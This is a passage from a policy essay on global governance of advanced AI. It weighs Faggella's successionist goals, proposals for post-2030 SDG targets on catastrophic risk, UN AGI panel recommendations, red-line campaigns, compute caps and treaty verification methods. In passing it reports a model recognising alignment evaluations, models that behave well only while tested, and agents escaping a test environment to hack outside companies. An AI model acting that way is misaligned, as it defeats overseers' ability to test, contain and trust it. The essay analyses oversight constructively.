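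In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), Émile Torres, a critic of the whole movement to go beyond humanity, argues that many of its members reject a takeover by separate machines but want posthumans who are transformed versions of people, perhaps with uploaded minds. Torres thinks this would still end the biological species. Faggella's early essays included both routes, so a government that signed up to "a beneficial transition" would not know which one it had accepted.

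### What survives without the transhumanism

A reader can reject all of this and keep a good part of the argument.

The assumption that brain enhancement will be widespread by the 2040s is the easiest to drop. It looks doubtful, because brain implants have so far gone mainly to small numbers of patients, while AI has advanced quickly. The case for shared goals depends little on it, since nations would have enough to quarrel over with superintelligence alone.

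The claim that humanity must die out or become something else is true of species over a long enough time, but it has almost no bearing on the next forty years. Faggella uses it to rule out leaving humanity as it is. Without it, people could choose to stay human and keep AI as a tool, at least for the foreseeable future. Nations would still have to choose between that and the alternatives, so dropping the claim removes support only for Faggella's own preference.

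Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, argues that the fight for control of AGI could cause a catastrophe long before AGI exists. He compares the competition to passengers fighting over a steering wheel, who can crash the car before it gets anywhere. For this to happen, two states only have to believe that the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

Faggella's assumption that people are amoral is stronger than it needs to be. He relies on psychological egoism, the theory that people always act in their own interests, which is hard to reconcile with people who give a kidney to a stranger. Governments can race out of fear without being selfish in this sense. The assumption also undermines his remedy, because amoral states would ignore shared goals whenever doing so served their interests. If states really are selfish, a more promising approach is to show them that racing is unlikely to benefit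 them. *Against racing to AGI* tries to do this by arguing that a race would make nuclear instability and other catastrophes more likely, and that the winner might not be able to dominate the losers.

There is still a strong case that existing priorities neglect a dangerous race, and a good case for transparency. A government can want to know whether its rival is building superintelligence even if it has no view about the galaxy's long-term future.

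Faggella's best reply is that "keep AI as a tool" is also a goal for the kind of intelligence nations create. Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, defended that goal at another of Faggella's symposiums, at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Faggella told Carson he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. But Carson's goal needs other countries to share it. If one state builds a superintelligence that takes over, countries that wanted AI to remain a tool no longer have that choice. This is a strong argument for some shared goals, and it applies equally to people who are horrified by the idea of a successor.

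### Whether arguing about final ends makes things worse

Governments cooperate on many subjects because they leave aside the question of what life is for. If a world body were going to decide what should come after humanity, followers of every religion and ideology would have a reason to fight for control of it, and the losers might never get another chance. Debating the question could also alarm a government that had not seen its rival's AI programme as an attempt to replace humanity.

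*Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Carolina Sanz de la Fuente* concerns a proposal that global society should support AI for enhancing humanity "and even generating a posthuman species". Sanz de la Fuente, who has a doctorate in ethics and practical theology, argued cautiously in favour while taking seriously Pope Leo XIV's emphasis on human dignity. If theologians can end up on either side, an international argument about goals could cause divisions within countries as well as between them.

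The Peace of Westphalia, the treaties of 1648 that ended the Thirty Years' War, supports Faggella's argument less than he thinks. He says he has drawn on it, but its negotiators settled who held which lands and which faiths people could practise in the Holy Roman Empire without settling which church was right. It is therefore a precedent for making peace without agreeing on ultimate ends.

He can fairly answer that Catholics and Protestants could live in neighbouring towns, whereas a superintelligence might not stay in the country that built it. He can add that refusing to discuss ends leaves the choice to whoever builds the technology first. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a worker at a big AI company who told her he could see no alternative to permanent rule by an AI once superintelligence arrived. He did not prefer that outcome, yet he sounded to her as if somebody else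 had already decided the question. He is only one anonymous man, but Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks the few people who want humans to get out of AI's way are very influential. In the comments on the forum post *Alignment and succession*, one reader points out that if might makes right, a stronger AI would have as good a claim to the future as humans have now.

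These replies are good reasons to hold the debate early and in public, but they do not show that governments must settle it before they cooperate. A public debate that does not end in a binding vote also gives people much less to fight over.

### Agreeing on what to do but not on why

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a way to cooperate without agreeing on ends in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). People often accept the same rule or decision for different reasons, without debating those reasons. For example, they may all want to protect an endangered species, though one thinks humans have duties to nature, another hopes the species will yield a medicine, and a third worries about the ecosystem. If they had to agree on the value of nature first, they might take too long to save the species.

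Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied this to AI researchers in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). The field seemed to have split between those worried about present harms, such as biased systems, and those worried about much more powerful AI in the future. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups work together on policies that served both, without giving up their own views. Protecting public debate from AI manipulation is a good example, since it matters for the next election and for any later decision about superintelligence.

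States disagree about more than researchers do, and they have armies, so the idea does not automatically apply to them. But in at least one encouraging case, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They could agree on this without a shared theory of human dignity because neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. The statement included no way to verify compliance, so it is a modest example.

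Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?* takes a similar approach to AGI itself. It sets out conditions that would prohibit dangerous development shortcuts but still allow AGI, and suggests that countries would accept these more easily than a complete ban. A government that wants AI to be a successor and one that wants it to be a tool could both agree to these conditions, because neither wants an AI to escape by accident.

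Faggella starts with ultimate values and reaches today's policies at the fourth step, while Sunstein's approach starts with the policies and may never get to the values. Starting with the values looks like a mistake, because Faggella himself thinks agreement on the far future is probably impossible.

He could reply that the agreement lasts only as long as the different reasons lead to the same action. Suppose both governments have tested a superintelligence and found it safe, meaning it does what its builders intend. One plans to hand it control of the state. The other regards that as the catastrophe the tests were meant to prevent. More testing will not help, because the governments no longer disagree about the facts. Research on steering AI also requires some idea of where to steer it, though transparency does not. I think this reply succeeds, but only for a decision that nations do not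 yet face, and rules on testing and disclosure could do a lot of good before then.

### Bargaining over the far future

If nations reach that decision and still disagree, they could try to compromise. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, philosophers at Forethought, examine this possibility in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They doubt that most people will come to share the correct moral view and act on it, even with far more time and better technology. They are more hopeful about trade between people with different values, who often want different things. Some might care most about keeping Earth wild and human, while others might want to fill distant galaxies with happy minds. Because there is only one Earth and a great many galaxies, each group could get most of what it wanted by giving up something it hardly cared about.

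MacAskill and Moorhouse also acknowledge ways this could fail. A group can extract concessions by threatening to do something the others find abhorrent, such as creating minds that suffer, and the damage from such threats could outweigh the gains from trade. Trade also requires that several groups have power. If one country or company controls everything, it has no need to trade with anyone. And trade can't satisfy some demands. A person who thinks no superintelligence should ever exist gets little comfort from a promise to keep it far away.

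Bargaining fits Faggella's view of human nature better than shared goals do. In the companion essay he wants an international order that brings broad benefits and "hedges directly against selfish motives", and a trade does not require anyone to be unselfish. His best reply to MacAskill and Moorhouse is therefore to claim them as allies. Nations cannot trade over futures until they have said which ones they want and which they could not bear, and his map of desirable and undesirable futures would identify these. They would also have to make the deal before anyone wins the race, while several of them still had something to offer.

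## The view that the next global goals should cover AI and catastrophic risk

Governments can say what they want from AI when talks on what should follow the SDGs open in 2027, while a deal over the far future may take much longer. Some people who like the SDG method think the next list of goals should fill a gap in the current one by covering AI and other catastrophic risks. Their proposal would require much less of governments than Faggella's because it doesn't address what should come after humanity.

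### Catastrophic risk as the missing goal

On 8 June 2021, María Aristizábal made this case on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. Aristizábal (2021), *GCRs mitigation*, calls reducing global catastrophic risks (GCRs) "the missing Sustainable Development Goal" in its subtitle.

She went through the 2030 Agenda and listed every target that might reduce such risks, with its indicators. Target 1.5, for example, is about resilience to disasters, and its indicators include how many people disasters kill or directly affect. Target 14.3 is about ocean acidification, and its indicator is the average acidity of seawater. The list has more than forty targets, more than twenty of them under the two goals on oceans and life on land. She found that environmental threats dominate and have the most specific targets, while AI and engineered pandemics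 are neglected. Target 3.d does cover early warning of health risks, but she thinks governments underestimated it.

She included any target that seemed like a way to reduce risk, and called the selection very rough. It contains targets on poaching, bribery and cultural heritage, which are unlikely to decide whether civilisation survives. Even with such loose criteria she found no target on AI, which makes the gap more convincing.

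Aristizábal's explanation is that people could see environmental damage when the idea of sustainable development took shape, but an AI disaster was still hard to picture. She is somewhat encouraged that environmentalists turned a vague worry about the distant future into things statisticians can count every year, and she thinks people who worry about AI might learn to do the same.

### Whether avoiding catastrophe comes before every other goal

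Most importantly, she argues that all the other goals depend on preventing catastrophes, so prevention doesn't compete with them. A large enough disaster would set back health, schooling and incomes together, so anyone who wants those things has a reason to prevent it, even if they don't care about people born in a thousand years.

Aristizábal's main example was Covid-19. The UN explained on its website that ending poverty mattered because the pandemic would push 71 million more people into extreme poverty. She thought this was backwards, since the figure was a reason to have prevented the pandemic. A donor who wanted more children in school might have achieved more by funding pandemic prevention than by funding education.

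The argument is sound, but how much priority governments should give AI depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a given policy would reduce the danger. Supporters of other goals also describe those goals as foundations. At the UN's yearly forum on the SDGs in July 2026, one speaker said that energy makes progress on all the other goals possible, and another called water the "medium of delivery" for food, security and human rights, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Summary report, 7–15 July 2026* (2026).

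A better reason to treat the worst risks differently is that extinction is permanent, whereas a country can recover from a drought or a bad decade for its schools. Aristizábal borrows the idea of a "risk budget" from the philosopher Toby Ord. Humanity can take only so much risk of destroying itself over its whole history, and no later generation can restore what an earlier one uses up.

She also admits that safety and development can conflict. Ending poverty might mean accepting somewhat less safety, as in the trade-off over open-weight models.

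### Extending the goals to 2050

Other researchers would keep the SDGs but give the world until 2050 to meet them, as Fuso Nerini, Mazzucato and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Extending the Sustainable Development Goals to 2050*, published in *Nature*. The ten authors include Vinuesa, who led the study of how AI might help or hinder each target. They want the goals to take account of AI and to draw more on the communities they affect, according to *Leading academics call for extending, reframing Sustainable Development Goals* (2024), from KTH, Fuso Nerini's university in Stockholm. One of the paper's targets for 2050 is food systems with net-zero emissions, according to Iiyama's summary for a Japanese agricultural research centre.

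Taking account of AI could mean several things, however. Iiyama's summary lists AI among the latest technologies that people should use to reach the goals. A government could use AI this way without restraining any dangerous models.

Fuso Nerini has also complained that governments keep neglecting the climate and biodiversity goals in practice. This is compatible with Aristizábal's finding that the environment dominates the list, because she was looking at what governments wrote down. The neglect should worry advocates of an AI target, since the environment already has the kind of detailed, measurable targets they want for AI.

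The Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN) also looks ahead to mid-century in its *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026), which has eight priorities for 2030 and beyond. One is to develop global governance frameworks for AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. Others include ending wars, moving military spending to peace and development, and introducing global taxes. The economist Jeffrey Sachs was a lead writer of this report and also one of the ten authors in *Nature*, so the two proposals are not fully independent.

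SDSN surveyed its own experts in 64 countries and the European Union, and more than 1,000 other people from 127 countries. Respondents broadly supported keeping the SDG framework after 2030, but stressed the need to carry it out better, with more money, stronger institutions and better use of data. Experts who belong to an SDG network presumably like the SDGs already, but the result suggests that many supporters of the framework see weak delivery as a bigger problem than missing subjects.

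María Pérez-Ortiz, a computer scientist at University College London, wants shared goals for a different reason. In *Position* (2026), she argued that AI research lacks the common direction that the SDGs give other fields, so researchers pick problems with convenient data and easy benchmarks. She thinks the Global Digital Compact and the UN's other efforts give researchers little guidance on what to study or which trade-offs to accept. She is mainly concerned about damage to ecosystems and societies, not an AI that escapes control, but her criticism also applies to safety research.

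### The report on AGI for former Assembly presidents

The most detailed proposal deals directly with AGI and comes from an expert group that the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly convened. The council dates from 1992 and consists of the Assembly's former presidents. In *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), David Wood compared it to Britain's House of Lords, where former politicians can show more wisdom than they did in office. But the council can only advise, whereas the Lords can delay a law.

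Jerome Glenn, head of the futures think tank The Millennium Project, chaired the group. Its members included Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's AI Panel; the computer scientist Stuart Russell; and Jaan Tallinn and Xue Lan, who have both been guests on Faggella's podcast. The group published its report on 28 May 2025 and warned that AGI could arrive within the decade (The Millennium Project, *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations*, 2025).

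They asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI, which would consider four mechanisms. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the former presidents, explains what each is for:

- A global observatory would track research relevant to AGI and give governments early warning of dangers.
- An international certification system would identify good practice and certify that AGI is secure, under control, not deceptive and in line with human values.
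- A UN framework convention would set shared objectives, with flexible protocols for managing risks and sharing benefits fairly.
- A feasibility study would examine whether the UN should have an AGI agency, on the assumption that AGI will be much harder to manage than nuclear technology.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. Governments agreed a framework convention on climate change in 1992, then added emissions limits for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. This approach lets states join before they have settled the hardest questions, but it can let them put those questions off for years.

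The observatory is the easiest of the four to defend because it could start with public information and would be useful even if governments agreed on nothing else. Certification has a more basic problem. In listing the risks, Glenn's group wrote that leading developers have no viable proposal for preventing them with high confidence. If the group is right, nobody yet knows how to do the testing that a certificate would require. An inspector could certify that a company had secured its facilities and followed a procedure, but a certificate of alignment with human values would, for now, give false assurance.

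Little has happened since. In May 2026, a year after publication, Glenn was still asking for a member state to request the special session. He also quoted Bengio as saying that the UN's AI Panel had no working group on AGI and that most members worried more about present harms, inequality and concentrated power. According to this second-hand account, both industry-linked members and ordinary academics resisted discussing loss of control. The Panel does have a group on misalignment and safety, but its members are unlikely to demand a goal on AGI soon.

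The proposals differ in how far they go beyond naming the problem:

| Proposal | Aim | Deadline | Indicator | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristizábal | Make reducing catastrophic risk part of the next goals | The next set of goals, perhaps as a step towards a longer-term aim | None drafted; climate indicators as a model | None; public embarrassment for governments that fall behind |
| Fuso Nerini and colleagues | Extend and update the SDGs, taking account of AI | 2050 | Measurable and feasible ones, in general | Voluntary by default, as an extension of the SDGs |
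| SDSN | Create global governance frameworks for AI and biotechnology, among eight priorities | 2030 and on to mid-century | A priority without a number | Stronger institutions and finance, in general |
| Glenn's group | Keep AGI under control and share its benefits | No fixed date; a special session soon | Certification, and tracking by an observatory | A convention that could bind the states that join |

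Only the convention could create legal duties, and it is a treaty rather than a goal.

### What an AI target might look like

None of these proposals includes a finished target for dangerous AI. One in the style of the SDGs might read: "By 2032, ensure that independent evaluators test every highly capable AI model for catastrophic dangers before its release." The indicator could be the share of such models released in the past year for which evaluators published a report beforehand.

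If companies in one country release twenty of these models in a year, and evaluators publish reports on fifteen of them in time, the country scores 75 per cent. Statisticians could use public documents to check most of this, including the release dates, who paid the evaluators and how long they had with each model.

But a government could raise the score to 100 per cent without testing any more models. It could let companies keep the five untested models for internal use, or hand them to the armed forces, so that they no longer counted as released. If the definition of "highly capable" depended on the computing power used in training, companies could also train a model just below the limit and improve it afterwards by other means.

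The tests could be easy, or the models could behave well only while being tested. Glenn's slides cite evidence that Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 often recognised when its alignment was being evaluated. The indicator also measures only whether somebody published a report, so a country could score 100 per cent in a year when every model failed.

A second indicator could count serious accidents, but a country that reported them well would look more dangerous than one that hid them. Pérez-Ortiz gives an example of how a measure can look good when the overall result is not. Self-driving technology cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by an average of 21 per cent, yet self-driving electric cars may emit about 8 per cent more than ordinary electric ones over their full life cycle.

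Progress on maternal mortality is easier to track because the indicator measures the harm itself, and a falling number means fewer women are dying. For an AI catastrophe, the number stays at zero until it is too late, so an indicator has to measure precautions. Some SDG indicators already do this. One under target 12.4 counts how many members of treaties on hazardous waste and chemicals send in the information those treaties require. A similar indicator would suit AI, but the treaties existed before the indicator did, and without an agreed duty to report on AI models there would be nothing equivalent to count.

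### Where the negotiations stand

No draft of the next agenda exists. In the Pact for the Future, governments decided to begin considering it at the high-level political forum in September 2027, as Bonaccorsi and Wagner of IISD explain. Informal talks have begun. Forus, an international network of civil society organisations, describes the process as "open and politically fluid" and expects money to be the most divisive issue. Scientists held workshops in Jakarta in 2024 and Stockholm in December 2025 to prepare their advice, according to IISD's SDG Knowledge Hub.

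The forum in July 2026 was the last before the negotiations open, and it suggested that they will be difficult. Governments voted to delete a reference to moving away from fossil fuels, although they had unanimously agreed to that wording at an earlier climate conference. Iran and Paraguay stressed that parts of the process are voluntary. If governments won't repeat an existing promise on fossil fuels, they will probably struggle to agree on commitments about AI, on which their armies and economies may depend.

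The United States is a particular difficulty because its government declared its opposition to the SDGs in 2025 and withdrew from more than 60 international organisations in January 2026. By SDSN's count, it voted with the majority on only 5 per cent of the General Assembly resolutions that had a recorded vote in 2025. The other members could adopt an AI target without US support, but the leading AI power would then have rejected that target.

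### Whether a longer list would weaken the goals

Governments are already failing to deliver most of what they promised. By July 2026, 37 per cent of SDG targets were on track or making significant progress, while one in seven had fallen below its 2015 starting point. Aid fell by 6 per cent in 2024 and 23.1 per cent in 2025. An extra goal would give officials something else to negotiate, fund and report on. The Nature editorial *The Sustainable Development Goals* (2024) makes this reservation, seeing merit in accounting for AI as long as the existing goals do not lose their urgency.

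Adding these goals need not cost much. The few countries that build the most capable models would bear most of the cost of safety testing, so it would take little money away from clinics in Malawi. Governments could also amend an existing target instead of adding a goal. Many of them already report on whether they have a national strategy for disasters, and they could agree that these strategies must cover AI and engineered pandemics. However, this might leave AI to civil protection departments that know about floods but have no experience with AI companies.

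A bigger danger for supporters of a safety goal is that governments will add an AI goal with a different aim. Governments prefer capacity-building, so the new goal would quite possibly be about giving more people access to AI. That could be a good goal, but it would not fill the gap Aristizábal found.

### Whether 2030 is too late

Negotiations on the SDGs took about two years, according to Kosolapova and Wagner, starting in 2013 when the General Assembly set up a 30-member working group. At the same pace, talks that began in September 2027 would produce new goals in 2029, in time for 2030.

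Useful statistics would take longer. In 2016, only 35 per cent of the SDG indicators had regular data from at least half of all countries. That share did not reach 69 per cent until 2025. If data on AI arrived as slowly, governments could not tell whether a target was working until well into the 2030s.

In his slides, by contrast, Glenn estimates that AGI that can rewrite and improve itself is two to five years away, between 2028 and 2031. Other forecasters expect it much later, but the UN's own Panel has warned that the opportunity for effective global governance may not last, according to UN News' *AI explained*. Aristizábal had already accepted in 2021 that some risks might be too urgent for voluntary goals after 2030 and might need binding rules instead.

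Governments don't have to wait for the whole agenda. The General Assembly can pass a resolution in any year, and some SDG targets were due as early as 2020. Governments could set an early AI target in 2027 and replace it when they had a better one. They could start an observatory even sooner.

A goal that arrives in 2030 could still be useful over forty years. If the first very capable systems do no lasting harm, people will keep building them, and the goal could give each new generation of officials a reason to keep testing them. But anyone who takes Glenn's dates seriously should work on the observatory and the treaty first, because a dangerous model could be running before governments have agreed on how to count it.

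## The view that binding limits and inspection matter more than goals

People who would put a treaty first think governments have plenty of goals but too few obligations. A government that cuts malaria deaths is better off whatever its neighbours do, so a voluntary goal may be enough to encourage it. But if a government stops its companies from building a dangerous AI system and a rival carries on, its country still faces the danger and has also fallen behind. Before it stops them, it will want proof that the rival has stopped too, which a shared goal doesn't provide.

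A government in that position may refuse to make even a weak promise. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding list of 20 principles. The United States and China declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by not holding back, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the same phrase to AI companies.

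The history of weapons treaties supports the demand for proof of compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without any inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running an enormous biological weapons programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 created an inspectorate, which has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. But Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, so inspectors have to search for undeclared weapons as well as check the declared ones.

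### From red lines to a halt

In this debate, a red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that governments consider too dangerous in any circumstances. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025. It asked governments to agree on such bans, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including both current co-chairs of the UN's AI Panel. The organisers' examples include AI that controls nuclear launches, AI that can copy or greatly improve itself without permission, and AI that nobody can shut down, though they do not endorse a particular list.

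The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. Its organisers held six workshops in five countries and found that people kept raising the same six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. They hoped that the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026 would produce an agreed list of bans, but the areas of agreement that emerged there included none.

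The closest thing to a success came on 21 September, when 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene governments when AI passed certain levels of capability. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the statement is not binding and does not define those levels. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. On 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to set up safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

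Some of the campaign's precedents are also weaker than they look. It counts a ban on mass surveillance as a red line that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have already adopted. But the ban is in a recommendation with no legal force, and several members run huge surveillance programmes. These facts are a good argument for binding obligations, but they don't show that states have already accepted them.

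An inspector also needs something more definite to check than "AI that can greatly improve itself". The usual answer is to limit computing power. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed this, modelled on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a much fuller draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe to continue, which might take decades.

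The draft would limit training by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, and training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval and monitoring. The upper limit would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using models that already existed. Governments would also ban research aimed at superintelligence.

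Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half its top speed, an H100 does roughly 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Sixteen would therefore reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years. A cheat could hide a medium-sized training run this way, but would struggle to hide a large one.

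On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for something milder in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. The letter urges the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). It does not ask for a slowdown now. The signatories want the tools in case one ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

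By early August, 1,324 people had signed the letter, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A company gives up little by supporting tools that do not exist yet, but it is unusual for so many people in an industry to ask for the means to restrain it.

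Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed only to the first step and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that such warnings from company leaders call for urgent work on international law. Amodei's plan starts with a step that one company can take immediately, whereas MIRI's draft depends on two rival governments agreeing to stop.

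### How inspectors could check

The most detailed account of how to verify such agreements is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues. Most of them work at RAND, an American research institute. They start from the fact that the largest AI projects need thousands of specialised chips running for months. These chips are expensive physical objects made in a handful of factories. If inspectors can account for nearly all the time that the world's large collections of chips spend running, little chip time is left for a secret project.

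Governments would first choose a rule that somebody can check, such as a limit on training or a requirement to test each powerful model before millions of people use it. Inspectors would do much of the same work under either rule, because they would have to find out which models, data and code the chips were running.

Companies and governments with large clusters of chips would then declare what they own and what they have used it for. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

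- The declared work happened as its owner described it.
- That work complied with the rule.
- The declared chips did not also do some other large job.
- Nobody has a large cluster that they failed to declare.

Suppose a company declares that it trained a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, or a million chip-days. Inspectors could pick random stretches of the training, repeat them on chips they trust, and see whether they get roughly the same result. They could also test the finished model for dangerous abilities and work out how long the declared training should have taken. If an efficient operator would need only 80 days, the company would have to explain what its chips were doing for the other 200,000 chip-days.

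None of this would reveal a cluster that the company never mentioned. To find one, Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory to their destruction and checking the location of random samples along the way. Older chips are harder to trace, and Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023 alone, by one estimate they cite. Scher and colleagues propose looking for them with sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, surprise inspections and spies. They don't think voluntary registration would work between the United States and China, since each would assume that the other was hiding chips.

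Companies and governments will not let a rival's inspectors copy their best models. One solution is a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that the inspectors supply and operate inside a building that the inspected country controls. The company brings in its model, and the inspectors run their tests. The country's guards block radio signals and make sure nobody leaves with a copy. Only a short answer comes out, such as "pass" or "fail".

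Some chips already support confidential computing, which can do a similar job without a special building. The inspectors and the company read and approve a testing program. The chip then runs it on encrypted data and signs the result, so the inspectors know which test it ran and the company knows its secrets are safe. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this in a pilot with Anthropic.

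In all, Baker and colleagues describe six methods of verification, each of which could in principle support all four checks:

| Method | What inspectors would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip ran, from a signed record | Existing features are probably hackable, and repairs may mean new chips |
| Taps on the links between chips | Whether the data traffic fits the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
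| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the chips did more work than their owner declared | Small jobs can hide within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Loyal or frightened staff may keep quiet |
| Interviews with staff | Whether different accounts agree | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | What the other side tried to hide | Third countries cannot easily confirm it |

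Using several methods makes cheating much riskier. If three independent methods each had an even chance of catching a violation, a cheat would escape all three only one time in eight. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, because a government that can intimidate its engineers weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. A cheat would also look for the weakest check, so excellent monitoring of declared data centres would achieve little if secret ones were easy to build.

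### What inspectors would miss

The system that Baker and colleagues describe mostly ignores small-scale computing, partly because monitoring it would intrude on ordinary people's machines. Training usually needs thousands of chips for months, but someone who steals a finished model can run it on far fewer. Most of the six methods would therefore probably not detect a small group using one stolen copy to plan an attack.

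A state could hide a data centre from satellites by putting it underground or underwater, or it could spread training over many small sites. Chip tracking or the people who built the sites might still reveal the project. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its first Gemini models, but a secret project will need fewer people who might talk if AI does more of the engineering.

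Research is even harder to inspect, because a better training method can start as a few pages of notes. Even a model that complies with a limit on computing could be dangerous.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Much of this scheme comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs. Countries declare their material and facilities, and inspectors count the material, check the design of buildings for hidden rooms, and install tamper-evident cameras. The agency has no power to punish anyone, so it mainly refers apparent violations to the UN Security Council.

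The agency also learned that declarations are not enough. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while they visited its declared sites. Governments later agreed on stronger powers to look for undeclared activity. The agency still often learns of violations from national intelligence services, which is one reason Baker and colleagues include spies among their six methods.

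Chips resemble enriched uranium in being scarce and hard to make, but they differ in important ways. Physics determines roughly how much material a bomb needs, and the IAEA uses a figure of about 8 kilograms for plutonium. The number of chips needed for a dangerous AI is not fixed, and better algorithms keep lowering it. A thief can also copy a trained model onto a disk and leave the original in place, which is impossible with plutonium. Finally, an inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but a chip looks the same whether it is being used to forecast the weather or train a weapon.

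The politics are different too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and required inspections only of the others, whereas an AI agreement would have to start with the two strongest powers. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better precedent, since each side admitted the other's inspectors to its missile bases from 1988.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs. The world has survived those four failures, but Scher and colleagues at MIRI think it might not survive one superintelligence. The agreement they propose would therefore have to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is the most successful treaty of its kind.

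### Reports, evaluators, benefits and penalties

Governments could start with measures that are useful even without a full treaty, such as reporting accidents. The 22 leaders asked for a system for sharing reports of serious incidents, and the United States and China announced their own channel for this in September 2026. A duty to report would also help show who was to blame for a violation. If a government must report illegal training on its territory and says nothing, other countries have some reason to think it was involved.

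Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within an AI company, as bank examiners do in some large banks. They could see models the company uses only internally, which a rule requiring tests before release would miss. They might also notice staff ignoring a safety procedure. The 2024 *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a group of Chinese and Western scientists called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, asks developers to take on the burden of proof and show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. Evaluators with enough access could judge whether a company had done so.

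But the pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, so a company can ask an evaluator it invited in to leave. Beijing also has no reason to trust an American evaluator's word about an American company. Embedded evaluators would reassure a rival state only if that state had a say in choosing them or could check their findings itself.

Countries that accept limits will want something in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members the peaceful benefits of nuclear technology, and Scher and colleagues' proposal would similarly offer its members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Only members could own or operate the supervised chips. Most developing countries have asked for AI of their own, so access could attract them more than warnings about superintelligence would. Inspectors could also confirm that a country was getting answers from the model it had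 been promised rather than a cheaper one. But remote access could leave a country dependent on whoever runs the data centre, as critics of the UN's plans already fear.

Penalties would start with sanctions, export controls and the loss of these benefits. If they failed, governments could sabotage a project or even attack it. Baker and colleagues list cyber and physical attacks among the options, and hope that threatening such penalties would be enough. MIRI's draft includes a process for settling disputes first. This is still awkward for anyone whose main aim is to prevent a war over AI, because the treaty would set out conditions for starting one. Its defenders can answer that a known threshold is safer than one a frightened government invents during a crisis.

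### Whether verification could be ready in time

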